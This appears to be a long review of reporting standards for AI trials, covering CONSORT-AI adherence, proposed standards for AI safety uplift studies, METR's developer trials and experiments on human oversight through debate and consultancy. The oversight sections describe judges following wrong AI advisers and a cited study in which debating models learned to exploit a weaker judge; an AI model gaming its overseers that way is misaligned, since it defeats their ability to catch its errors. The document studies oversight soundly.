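| Item | 2024 review (65 trials) | Zhong and colleagues (19 trials) | Ko and colleagues (74 reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use, in title or abstract | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| How output fed into decisions | 100% | 74% | 51% |
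| Version | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Access to system or code | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| Analysis of errors | Low | 11% | 36% |
| Handling of poor data | Low | 11% | 0% |

The reviews agree that authors nearly always explain what a system is for but often leave out what someone would need to check or repeat the trial. The differences between columns support few other conclusions, because the guidelines do not say how to score adherence and each review team makes up its own rules, as Zeng and Liu point out in *Artificial intelligence tools for automating assessments of reporting guideline adherence*. Ko and colleagues scored strictly, giving credit for the version item only if authors also said whether the version had changed during the trial and whether earlier studies had used the same one. When they gave partial credit instead, the score for describing how researchers obtained and selected input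 data rose from 12% to 46%. The score for handling poor data rose only from 0% to 5%, so that item was poorly reported under either rule.

Reviewers can disagree even when they use the same checklist. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) rescored the 41 trials from the early review. Their agreement with the original scores was 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They also tested six language models, all now long out of date. The best matched the original review on 86.5% of judgments and Luo's team on 81.6%. Some apparent model errors may therefore reflect disagreement between people about what a checklist item means.

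Ko and colleagues found that all 23 reports in which clinicians used the AI explained how its output contributed to decisions, but only six of the 38 in which patients or other laypeople used it did so. This gap is especially relevant to studies with novices. Laypeople have less knowledge to help them spot a wrong answer, so it is more important for readers of those trials to know what instructions the users received.

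### Endorsement without enforcement

Trials in journals that endorse CONSORT tend to be better described. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, in which trials in endorsing journals were better reported on 25 of 27 items. They add that this cannot prove that endorsement improves reporting, because endorsing journals may attract better-run trials or employ more editors.

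A journal's endorsement of a reporting guideline may amount to one line in its instructions to authors. All five journals in the COMPare audit endorsed CONSORT but published papers with undeclared changes to trial outcomes. The 65 trials in the 2024 review appeared in 52 journals, of which 28 required the general CONSORT checklist, but only two required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it. The group behind CONSORT-AI had written to the editors of more than 110 journals, so lack of awareness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

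The two trials from journals that required CONSORT-AI had a median score of 100%, but two trials are far too few to show that a requirement works. The evidence on the general checklist is somewhat better, with a median of 92% for the 30 trials from journals that required it and 82% for the other 35. As with the older comparisons, though, the stricter journals may differ in other ways.

Authors who cite a guideline do not always follow it fully. Among the reports that Ko and colleagues reviewed, the nine that cited CONSORT-AI together fully reported 64% of the applicable items, compared with 47% for the other reports. Reports that cited CONSORT-AI were not clearly more likely to give full details of the AI version.

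Hopewell and colleagues recommend that authors submit a completed checklist showing where the manuscript covers each item. The checklist helps only if somebody reads those passages. The 2024 review suggests that journals' submission systems could automatically supply the right checklist once authors enter the study type. Authors would then no longer need to work out which guideline applies. This would add little work for editors, though they would still have to send back papers that omit the version number.

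### Full reports of weak trials

A high checklist score does not show that a trial was well designed or conducted. Chan and colleagues warn that the protocol of a poorly designed trial could cover every item "by fully describing its inadequate design and conduct features". Hopewell and colleagues likewise say that CONSORT is not a tool for assessing quality.

The wrist trial could follow CONSORT-AI perfectly and still have only ten fractures in each group, or use doctors who had helped to develop the software. Full reporting would at least let readers see these weaknesses. But a busy reader, or a company's marketing department, might treat "reported according to CONSORT-AI" as an endorsement of the result. Anyone deciding whether to trust the result still has to check whether the comparison was fair and the sample large enough.

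The checklists may still improve research indirectly. A team that has to write down how it will handle unreadable images has to choose a method before the trial starts. SPIRIT-AI deserves more effort than it usually gets, because a gap noticed in a protocol can still be fixed. After the trial, authors can only admit that they didn't record the AI system's version or look for errors.

### Checklists for fixed systems and trials of chatbots

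When Liu's group searched ClinicalTrials.gov in May 2019, it found 316 registered AI trials, only seven with published results. Most medical AI at the time did one narrow job, such as finding polyps during a bowel examination. The experts who agreed on the items discussed systems that keep learning from new data but left them out because they knew of no real examples in healthcare. Leaving them out was reasonable in 2020, but many trials now test general-purpose chatbots that developers update every few months.

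Ko and colleagues distinguish between items that researchers neglect and items that do not suit this kind of system. Access to the system or its code seems to be neglected, since reports that cited CONSORT-AI covered it more often. The items on input data are a poor fit. A hospital can reject an X-ray below a set resolution, but a patient talking to a chatbot creates the input during the conversation. A "poor-quality" question might be vague, leave out a symptom or contain a false assumption, and nobody can screen it before the chatbot answers. The item on poor-quality data applied to 72 reports, and none covered it fully.

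(The experts had doubts about this item from the start. At the meeting that settled the CONSORT-AI list, 77% voted to include it, just short of the required 80%. It passed with 97% after they reworded it.)

Researchers can still describe the input by reporting whether participants typed freely or filled in a template, what instructions they had, and what they were not allowed to enter, such as a patient's name. These details matter because wording affects the answers. Ko and colleagues cite evidence that changing how a query is written can shift a language model's accuracy by between 8% and 50%.

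The version item fits better but requires too little detail. "GPT-4" was the name of several models that performed differently, and developers may update a chatbot without telling its users. The product may also let the model search the web or a set of documents, and it gives the model a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that users do not normally see. The same model can therefore give different answers through a public website than through the interface that programmers use.

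No CONSORT-AI item specifically covers the system prompt or randomness settings such as temperature, and only 20 of the 74 reports gave the system prompt. Two trials could name the same model and still have tested systems that behave differently. Ko and colleagues describe a simulation in which researchers repeatedly gave GPT-4o four emergency cases. At the lowest temperature, its leading diagnosis was always right when it had physical examination findings. At a temperature of 1, accuracy fell to 89.4%, and the average number of different diagnoses across runs rose from 4.5 to about 26.

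Some of this information is unavailable to researchers. Half of the reports tested ready-made commercial products, and a team that uses a public chatbot usually cannot see its system prompt or track every update. The team can at least report which website or app participants used, on what dates, and which settings were visible. Researchers who need a stable system can use the API and choose a dated version of the model, though this will differ slightly from the public product.

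Errors are also harder to define for a mental health chatbot than for software that looks for fractures on X-rays, because experts may disagree about whether a reply was bad. The 2024 review reported that the error item was difficult to score for chatbots like this. Researchers could define a harmful reply in the protocol and have two people rate a random sample of conversations without knowing the participants' outcomes.

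### Newer guidelines for language models

The 2025 revisions of CONSORT and SPIRIT did not solve these problems, because they left the AI extensions unchanged. Hopewell and colleagues advise authors to keep using the existing extensions until their developers update them to match the new checklist. Authors therefore have to combine a 2025 checklist with an extension built on the 2010 one, and the numbering no longer matches. Item 19 covers harms in the 2010 checklist, so the extension puts the analysis of errors there. In the 2025 checklist, item 19 covers whether the staff who enrolled participants could see the random allocation sequence.

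Other groups have written guidelines specifically for language models:

| Guideline | Studies it covers | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Developing, adjusting and evaluating language models in healthcare | Model name and version, last date of training, later adjustments, prompts |
| MI-CLAIM-GEN (2025) | Clinical research on generative models | Every component, including tools that search documents, and steps to protect privacy |
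| CHART (2025) | Chatbots that give health advice | A 12-item checklist and a diagram of the method |
| REFINE (2026) | Medical research on language models and similar general-purpose models | One standard that also covers medical imaging, with an online version |

Mese and Kocak (2026) present REFINE as a comprehensive standard based on expert consensus. But none of the four was written specifically for randomised trials, so authors still need CONSORT to report details such as how they assigned participants and whom they excluded from the analysis. Few trial reports seem to use the newer checklists so far. Only one of the 74 reports cited TRIPOD-LLM, although many of those trials must have been under way before it came out.

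Ko and colleagues want an extension of CONSORT-AI that borrows from TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLAIM-GEN. Authors would report the model and any added components, the dates of use, the method of access, the system prompt and the settings, instead of a single version number. They would also explain what participants could enter and how the system processed that input before it reached the model. An official extension would take another round of surveys and meetings, but researchers could start reporting nearly all of this now in a one-page appendix. They could also save every conversation, because a transcript shows exactly what each participant asked and what the system answered, which is better evidence than any general description of the input.

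## Reporting standards proposed for AI safety studies

Researchers who study a chatbot often have only a product name to report, and the developer may change the product halfway through the study. This makes the study harder to replicate than a drug trial, which can name a compound and a dose so that another laboratory could make the same pill ten years later. Several research groups have proposed reporting standards that try to address this and other problems of AI experiments.

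### What researchers struggle to control

Paskov and colleagues asked their 16 interviewees what had made their uplift studies difficult. One, who was planning a cybersecurity study, had noticed that a public model could run code and install software. Soon the team was seeing "a lot more refusals from the same exact model". The developer had updated the model, and the team could no longer get the earlier version.

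If an update reaches every participant at the same stage, the two groups are still comparable, but the trial measures the effect of a changing product. The result is harder to interpret if some people in the AI group use one version and some use another. Developers could solve this by keeping a fixed version available until the study ends, but researchers cannot require this.

Participants in the comparison group of an uplift study can also use AI, perhaps just by opening another browser tab. One interviewee pointed out that people in a drug trial who don't receive the drug usually can't obtain it elsewhere. If 40% of people succeed at a task with AI and 20% without it, but 30% of the comparison group secretly use it, that group's success rate rises to 26%. The measured benefit then shrinks from 20 percentage points to 14, which makes the model look safer than it is.

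To prevent cheating, some teams lend participants locked-down laptops, block websites or schedule the two groups at different times. Researchers can also offer an amnesty at the end, so that people can admit to cheating without losing their pay. But if they then drop those who cheated from the analysis, the comparison group may lose its most determined members and no longer resemble the other group. Bonuses give volunteers something like a real attacker's motivation, but they also make cheating more tempting.

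Skill with AI varies a great deal. The one interviewee from an AI company expected a complete beginner to gain little from a model at first, but much more after six months of practice. Researchers can train participants or measure their skill beforehand, but they also have to decide whether to study how much the model helps today's users or how much it will help once people have had a year or two to learn. A developer deciding on a release needs to know both.

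Participants always know whether they have access to AI, so enthusiasm or disappointment can affect how hard they work. Researchers can hide group assignments from graders and analysts, but this removes only part of the problem.

Readers can't see many of these choices because of secrecy. One interviewee complained that model reports often leave out basic facts about an uplift study: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?"

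### When developers would not work without AI

METR's trials of software developers show how quickly a good study design can stop working. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI could be used for each one.

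This design avoids some of the problems the interviewees described. Because each programmer worked both with and without AI, differences in skill between people could not explain the result. The programmers defined each task before they knew whether it was assigned to the AI group, so AI could not inflate the score by producing more code. Many also recorded their screens, and the researchers found only three cases of cheating in 54 recordings.

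Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to other kinds of programming or to later models.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). By February 2026, METR had concluded that the results were unreliable. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they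 didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse.

Holding back tasks can greatly change the estimate. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to half an hour each, so it reduces the total from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30%. If the programmer holds back three of the four tasks on which AI helps, the remaining seven take 14 hours without AI and 12.5 with it, and the estimated saving falls to about 11%.

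Some programmers also abandoned tasks after learning that they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they could not easily say how long a task had taken. METR believes that AI was speeding up programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated a 20% speedup, using assumptions that deliberately favored a high estimate to explore how much of the speedup selection might have hidden.

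Every alternative METR is considering has a drawback. If each person used AI for all tasks or none, nobody would have a reason to hold back particular tasks, but more people might refuse to join, and the trial would have less statistical power. Set tasks would prevent people from choosing which tasks to do, but would make the trial less realistic. Shorter trials with higher pay might keep more people in. METR also hopes to learn from questionnaires, although the first trial showed that programmers can badly misjudge their own speed.

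CONSORT, a standard checklist, requires authors to account for everyone who entered the trial. This would have revealed the abandoned tasks, but CONSORT has no item for tasks that participants never submitted. A checklist for AI trials should include one, along with a count of people who declined to take part because they might have to work without AI. Oversight experiments may soon need both items too, if professional reviewers come to rely on AI as much as these programmers do.

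### STREAM and tests without participants

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for model reports, but it covers benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge rather than human-AI experiments. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that a model answers without human participants. The proposal sets out 28 reporting criteria, and McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, campaign groups and AI companies.

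The criteria cover the threat that a test relates to, how graders scored the answers, how testers tried to get the best performance from the model, the results, the human comparison, and how the developer interpreted the findings. Each criterion has a minimum requirement worth half a point and a fuller one worth a full point. For example, a developer earns half a point for stating which version of the model it tested and which safeguards were on. To earn the full point, a developer that tested an earlier version than the one it released must also estimate the difference in ability between the two.

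Most of this resembles CONSORT-AI, but the criteria on interpretation go further. A developer should state which results would have changed its conclusion, and whether it had put this on record beforehand. In one invented example, a company tells the British and American AI institutes in advance that any three of five findings would raise the model's risk rating. One of the five is an uplift of at least 30 percentage points for novices. A developer should also report how much time its staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

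These rules concern disclosure, so a developer can get full credit for the preregistration part by stating that it preregistered nothing. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report could meet the standard even if the tests were badly flawed.

STREAM sensibly lets a developer leave out a dangerous detail without losing points if the developer shows it to an independent body, such as an AI institute, and prints that body's statement about it in the model report. Readers then have to trust the outside body, but they no longer depend on the developer's word alone.

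The scored criteria do not cover uplift studies or red-teaming. An appendix gives provisional advice on uplift studies, drawn from interviews with people who have run them. It recommends that researchers explain how they chose the task and recruited participants, what the sample was large enough to show, and how they prevented cheating. It also recommends describing participants' experience with AI, any training they received, the models used, and whether the safeguards were on.

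The appendix covers practical problems well. Some teams limit the comparison group to the internet as it was in 2023, which is hard to arrange now that search engines include AI answers. If only the AI group receives training, that training may also teach the group some biology, so it is better to train both groups. In a shared laboratory, one careless participant can contaminate equipment and ruin another participant's results. But the advice has no scoring system, and for most statistical matters it refers researchers to CONSORT, SPIRIT and other existing guidelines.

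Government guidance leaves a similar gap. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of national AI institutes, covers only automated evaluations. In Canada, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state a test's purpose, the setting it should inform, and its methods and data. This advice is sound for any study but much less specific than a trial checklist.

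### The 33 guidelines for trials with people

Kelly and colleagues give 33 guidelines for randomised trials that measure how AI affects people, each with practical steps and a reason. Many cover how to run a trial as well as how to report it. Under the guidelines, researchers should name one primary outcome, measure participants' skill with AI before assigning them to groups, and track who actually used it. The main analysis should keep all participants in the groups they were assigned to, including those who broke the rules on using AI. Researchers should also declare any help from an AI company whose product they are testing, even if it was only free access.

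The guidelines also address confusion over the word "uplift". Kelly and colleagues found that RAND, a research organisation, used it for any improvement in human performance, while the UK's AI institute reserved it for help with harmful tasks. OpenAI had used it for the difference between one model and the next, which involves no people. Two reports of "low uplift" may therefore describe different things.

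The most contentious guideline is a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new claims about AI's effects. Kelly and colleagues propose it to keep false positives from setting bad precedents in a young field. They suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. With a two-sided test and 80% power, a trial would need roughly 170 to 300 people in each group, compared with 100 to 175 at the usual threshold. A trial with 110 people in total, the median in the interviews, would have about a 55% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 at the usual threshold and less than a 25% chance at 0.005.

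A strict significance threshold is wrong for a study of misuse because it makes a dangerous effect easier to miss. Kelly and colleagues soften the rule by treating p-values as a scale, so that a weaker result can still count as "suggestive", and they recommend considering equivalence tests where researchers expect little or no effect. Still, the threshold should depend on whether a false positive or a missed effect would be worse. A strict threshold suits a test of a company's claim that its new tool helps people catch AI errors, because a false positive would create misplaced confidence.

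Kelly and colleagues also rank studies by how far outsiders can check them:

| Level | What it involves |
|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure | Authors state whether they preregistered the study, shared data and so on |
| 2. Sharing | They post the plan, data, code and materials where others can use them |
| 3. Verification | An independent party confirms that these are complete and that the code works |
| 4. Repeatability | Others repeat the analysis, try different analyses, or run the study again with new people |

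The higher a study ranks, the more strongly its authors may state their conclusions. METR has posted the data from both trials, which counts towards Level 2, and the outside reanalysis is a small step towards Level 4. The ranking suits ordinary research better than work on weapons. Each of the first three levels builds on the one before, so a biology study whose data must stay secret apparently cannot rise above Level 1, even if an AI institute has checked every record. Adding STREAM's outside statements to the ranking would be useful.

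### Human baselines and RAND's suggestions

Many developers compare a model's benchmark score with that of human experts, and a poor comparison can overstate or understate the model's relative ability. A 2025 checklist by Kevin Wei and colleagues covers these human baselines, and McCaslin and colleagues draw on it for their own criteria. A developer should report how many people took the test, who they were, how it recruited and paid them, and how long they had. If the experts were tired or badly paid, their scores may be too low, making the model look more dangerous than it is. It also matters whether the people and the model took the same test, because developers sometimes shorten the human version to save money.

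RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations*, also from 2025, is broader ("GPAI" means general-purpose AI). According to Kelly and colleagues, it covers an evaluation's design, implementation, execution and documentation. Its checklist includes preregistering the analysis, describing the prompts and computing budget, and giving a score for comparison. Both documents are useful for planning, but a human baseline shows only how well experts do without the model, not how much the model would help them, which is what an uplift trial measures.

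### How the proposals compare with the medical checklists

The next table compares STREAM and the 33 guidelines with the AI items in CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI. "New" marks anything those medical items do not cover.

| What authors should report | CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI | STREAM, for benchmarks | STREAM's advice on uplift studies | Kelly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use and users | Yes | Matched, as threat and type of attacker | Matched | Matched |
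| Version, and changes during the study | Yes | Matched | Partly | Matched |
| Source and selection of inputs | Yes | Matched, for test questions | Missing | Partly |
| Handling of poor or missing inputs | Yes | Missing | Missing | Partly |
| Users' skill and training | Yes | No users | Matched | Matched |
| How output fed into decisions | Yes | No users | Missing | Partly |
| Analysis of errors | Yes | Missing | Missing | Partly |
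| Access to the system or its code | Yes | Missing | Missing | Partly |
| Prompts and model settings | No | New | Partly | New |
| Safeguards on or off | No | New | New | Missing |
| Comparison group's access to AI | No | No users | New | New |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | No | New | Missing | Partly |
| Outside check of secret details | No | New | Missing | Partly |
| Time between results and release | No | New | Missing | Missing |

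Kelly and colleagues also tell authors to attach a completed CONSORT-AI or SPIRIT-AI checklist, so a team that followed all 33 guidelines would cover the first eight rows.

The most serious gap is in reporting how people used the model's answers. If novices fail at a laboratory task, readers need to know whether the model gave bad advice or the novices ignored good advice, because a better model would fix only the first problem. Kelly and colleagues recommend collecting chat logs and interviewing participants, but do not specifically require authors to report how often people followed the model's advice. An uplift trial could borrow the CONSORT-AI item on how people used the answers almost word for word.

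### What model reports contain so far

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, which did not exist when the reports were published. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives to each other, which leaves 23 to compare. At least one report partly met 16 of these, and at least one fully met eight.

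No single report came close to that combined total. For the best-described test in each report, the number of applicable criteria at least partly met was 11 of 20 for OpenAI's o3, 11 of 23 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three reports included a sample question, a full account of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or a description of the results that would have changed the conclusion. These were among the most detailed reports of their time, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse.

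The omissions could change how a reader saw the risk. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting. It had used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's designers later recommended a harder format, in which the model must find every correct answer, and on that version o3 did clearly better than o1, scoring 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but few readers would have known that this format could hide an improvement. Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

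These scores are a baseline for measuring STREAM's influence, but nobody seems to have published a comparable assessment of 2026 reports. There is little other evidence of uptake. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks before release, follows the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard along with its own principles. It has published some of its assessments separately from the developer's report. This is progress on independence, though the assessments mostly test models without human participants.

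OpenAI warned in an August 2026 update that readers should generally not compare new scores with those in older reports, because its graders, data and policies change. In the update, OpenAI published scores for an earlier model beside those for GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers can compare those two models fairly. But following a risk across several years of reports will be difficult.

### What the law requires

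Current legal duties mostly concern a company's overall safety process. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A summary could probably meet this requirement without giving an uplift study's sample size or primary outcome.

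New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires safety frameworks and prompt reports of serious incidents. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time and adds yearly independent audits from 2028. Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. None of these measures requires publishing the design and results of each study. Auditors could still ask to see them and would then need a standard to judge them by.

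The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to study-level reporting. Developers who sign it send the EU's AI Office a model report describing their evaluations and results, with samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The public sees much less, because the code requires developers to publish at most a summary.

### Burden, deadlines and untested benefits

The objection that reporting standards require too much work applies to some proposals more than others. It is weaker against STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues intended to add little work beyond a rigorous evaluation and which comes with a three-page template. Many of its criteria take only a few sentences to meet, since a developer already knows which version it tested and how many questions it asked.

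Kelly and colleagues admit that their guidelines may be too demanding for smaller teams, mainly because of the sample sizes. The Active Site laboratory trial cost about $12,000 per participant. At that rate, a trial with the 340 to 600 people needed under the 0.005 threshold would cost roughly $4 million to $7 million. Small teams could reasonably adopt the reporting guidelines and ignore the threshold, as long as they are frank about what their study could detect.

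Release schedules are a harder problem. SecureBio had access to pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 only from 2 to 9 April 2026, which is too short for an eight-week laboratory trial. But researchers can write most of the plan months earlier, then add the model's version and settings when they get access. If the trial finishes after the release, the developer can publish the results as an update and state what it knew when it decided to release the model.

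There is no direct evidence that any of these proposals improves safety research. Kelly and colleagues say so about their own guidelines, which nobody has piloted yet. STREAM's developers had five people score two model reports with a draft and clarified the wording where needed, but this tested whether scorers agree, not whether readers judge risks any better. Checklists have an encouraging record in medicine, but that does not settle whether they would improve safety research.

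Scoring the 2026 reports with STREAM would show whether reporting has improved, but not whether STREAM was the cause. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were already becoming more detailed. An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could write two accounts of the same flawed uplift study, one in the usual model-report style and one following a checklist, and give each reviewer one at random. If reviewers given the checklist version don't find more of the flaws, the checklist needs changing before anyone makes it compulsory.

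## How experiments on human oversight of AI were registered and reported

Under most of these standards, researchers should name a primary outcome in advance. This choice matters more than usual in an experiment on human oversight, because the same data can count as a success on one outcome and a failure on another.

### Outcomes that can disagree

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "human augmentation" to mean that a person and an AI system together do better than the person alone, and "synergy" to mean that they do better than either one alone. Suppose a person answers 70% of questions correctly alone, an AI system answers 90% correctly, and the person scores 85% after seeing the AI's answers. This is human augmentation but not synergy, because the AI scores higher without the person supervising it.

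Neither measure shows whether the person catches the AI's mistakes. If there are 100 yes-or-no questions and the AI gets 10 wrong, two supervisors could both score 85% in very different ways:

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers accepted, out of 90 | 85 | 78 |
| Wrong AI answers corrected, out of 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Final score | 85 | 85 |

Supervisor A is useless as a safeguard. Supervisor B catches most of the AI's errors but also overrules 12 of its right answers. Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones, so a paper needs to report both rates to demonstrate appropriate reliance.

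A human-AI pair is more accurate than the AI alone only if the person corrects more of the AI's answers than they spoil. When the AI is right 90% of the time, a person who corrects half of its errors can spoil at most 5.6% of its right answers. When the AI is right 99% of the time, the limit is 0.5%. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) reports that, in seven clinical case studies, a large advantage for the AI could also make people less likely to correct it.

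Synergy is therefore a very demanding standard for oversight of a strong model, and sometimes the wrong one. Using the AI alone is an option only for someone who already trusts it. According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the 2024 paper, one reviewer objected that people supervise AI in high-stakes work because they fear rare failures, which average accuracy does not capture. If one answer in a thousand would cause a disaster, a supervisor who catches it may be worth having even if they make several harmless answers worse. Vaccaro and colleagues added a discussion of this problem but still had to rely on the average scores that most experiments report.

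Rare errors are hard to study because it takes many trials to observe enough of them. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) found in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* that the typical experiment gives each participant 30 main trials. If 200 people each check 30 answers and 1% of the answers are wrong, they will see only 60 errors in total. Researchers usually make errors far more common than that, but a participant who has just seen several mistakes may be more alert than a supervisor who hasn't seen one for weeks.

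In their paper on uplift studies, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Few researchers do all three. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) collected 1,955 comparisons between people with and without generative AI, and only 171 included a score for the AI alone. For the other 91%, readers cannot tell whether the person added anything to what the AI could do alone.

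### Human judges of AI debates

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a method of overseeing AI. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time.

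*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts that two experiments in 2022 found no benefit from debates of one or two turns on hard reading-comprehension questions. Experiments in 2023 and 2024 were more successful when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. A 2024 study with language models as judges found that, without this advantage, debate did not consistently beat answering the question directly.

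In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested 68 people with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19, 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. The participants judged factual claims about the disease in 896 sessions with GPT-4o. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Final accuracy was 15.2 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy among mainstream judges, and 4.7 points higher among sceptics, a difference that was not statistically significant.

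Average accuracy changed little under consultancy because a large gain and a large loss mostly offset each other. The judges mostly followed the adviser, whether it was right or wrong. Combining the subgroups in Rahman and colleagues' results shows that accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser argued for the right answer and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one.

A more capable adviser can make this worse. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. Training a model to win approval could add to the problem, because the model may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training against a weaker judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit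 the judge. That judge was a language model, so the study doesn't show how well the same tricks would work on people.

For their own experiments, Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Among people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). In the consultancy group, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

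This is evidence that debate changed minds in the right direction more often than in the wrong one. But the percentages represent an increase from 38 to 53 right answers among only 92 people, who started below the 50% expected from guessing. If all 92 had guessed at the end, their score would have been at least as far from 50% about one time in six. The final scores also don't clearly separate debate from consultancy, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. "Debate improved accuracy and consultancy did not" therefore sounds like a stronger result than "debate beat consultancy", which needs its own test.

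Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. People who read a debate on one question and then answered another on the same subject scored 58.4%, which was not significantly better than chance. They note that this was almost the same as the main debate group's score. But the true difference could plausibly have been from 15 points lower to 13 points higher, so an equivalence test with any reasonable margin would not have shown the scores to be equivalent.

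The researchers obtained the paper's highest score for people, 65.3%, by combining several judges' answers after the experiment and giving more weight to the confident ones; the judges did not actually vote. The rule is sensible, but there are many ways to combine answers, and readers would have more reason to trust this one if the researchers had named it in a dated plan.

GPT-5.2 scored 85% on questions from the same set before it saw any debate, so human oversight failed badly by the synergy standard. But this comparison assumes that the model answers honestly, which is what a supervisor is there to check.

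### Checking a model by questioning it

Recchia and colleagues ran the best-documented of these experiments. They asked 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had chosen the questions so that its first answer was right on three of the four.

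The team preregistered its hypotheses, analyses and rules for excluding participants. Its key prediction was that people with the model would beat the model alone, and it chose a sample large enough for 85% power to detect a small effect in that test. People with the model scored 71% and the model alone scored 75%, a significant difference in the opposite direction to the one predicted (p = 0.007). The paper plainly reports the failed prediction and lists the errors in the plan that the team had to correct. Some of the planned statistical models did not run properly, so the team also reported simpler versions.

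The published figures also show why the people did worse than the model. Each of the 192 people saw one question that the model had first answered incorrectly, and 72 of them (38%) got it right. But they also got about 18% of the other questions wrong, although the model's first answers to those were right. Because the model was right three-quarters of the time, people needed to correct more than 54% of its errors to make up for the ones they introduced.

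Even 38% overstates how well participants detected errors. When Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations behind that figure, they found that the model had argued for the right answer in 20 of them, despite its earlier mistake. In another 12, the person seemed to have clicked the wrong button, already knew the answer, looked it up elsewhere or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, people caught the model in a contradiction or pieced together the answer from what it told them, so they detected about 21% of the errors by questioning it.

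Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, and their confidence matched their accuracy less well than in the other group. They did better than the other group on the questions the model had got wrong. This finding was exploratory, but it is the study's most promising one for catching errors, and it deserves a new experiment with error detection as the primary outcome.

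In a second experiment, participants used the internet to check long answers by GPT-4, and one group also received GPT-4's guidance on how to check them. This guidance resembles an AI-written critique, since both are meant to help people find faults in the model's work, but it gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

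These results are less hopeful than those of a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a model did better than either the model alone or people without it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the study's data and found that, on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The successful participants may simply have given their own answer when they knew it and trusted the model when they didn't. That strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't, so it will become less useful as models improve. The reanalysis was exploratory, but the pattern appeared in both the original data and a replication.

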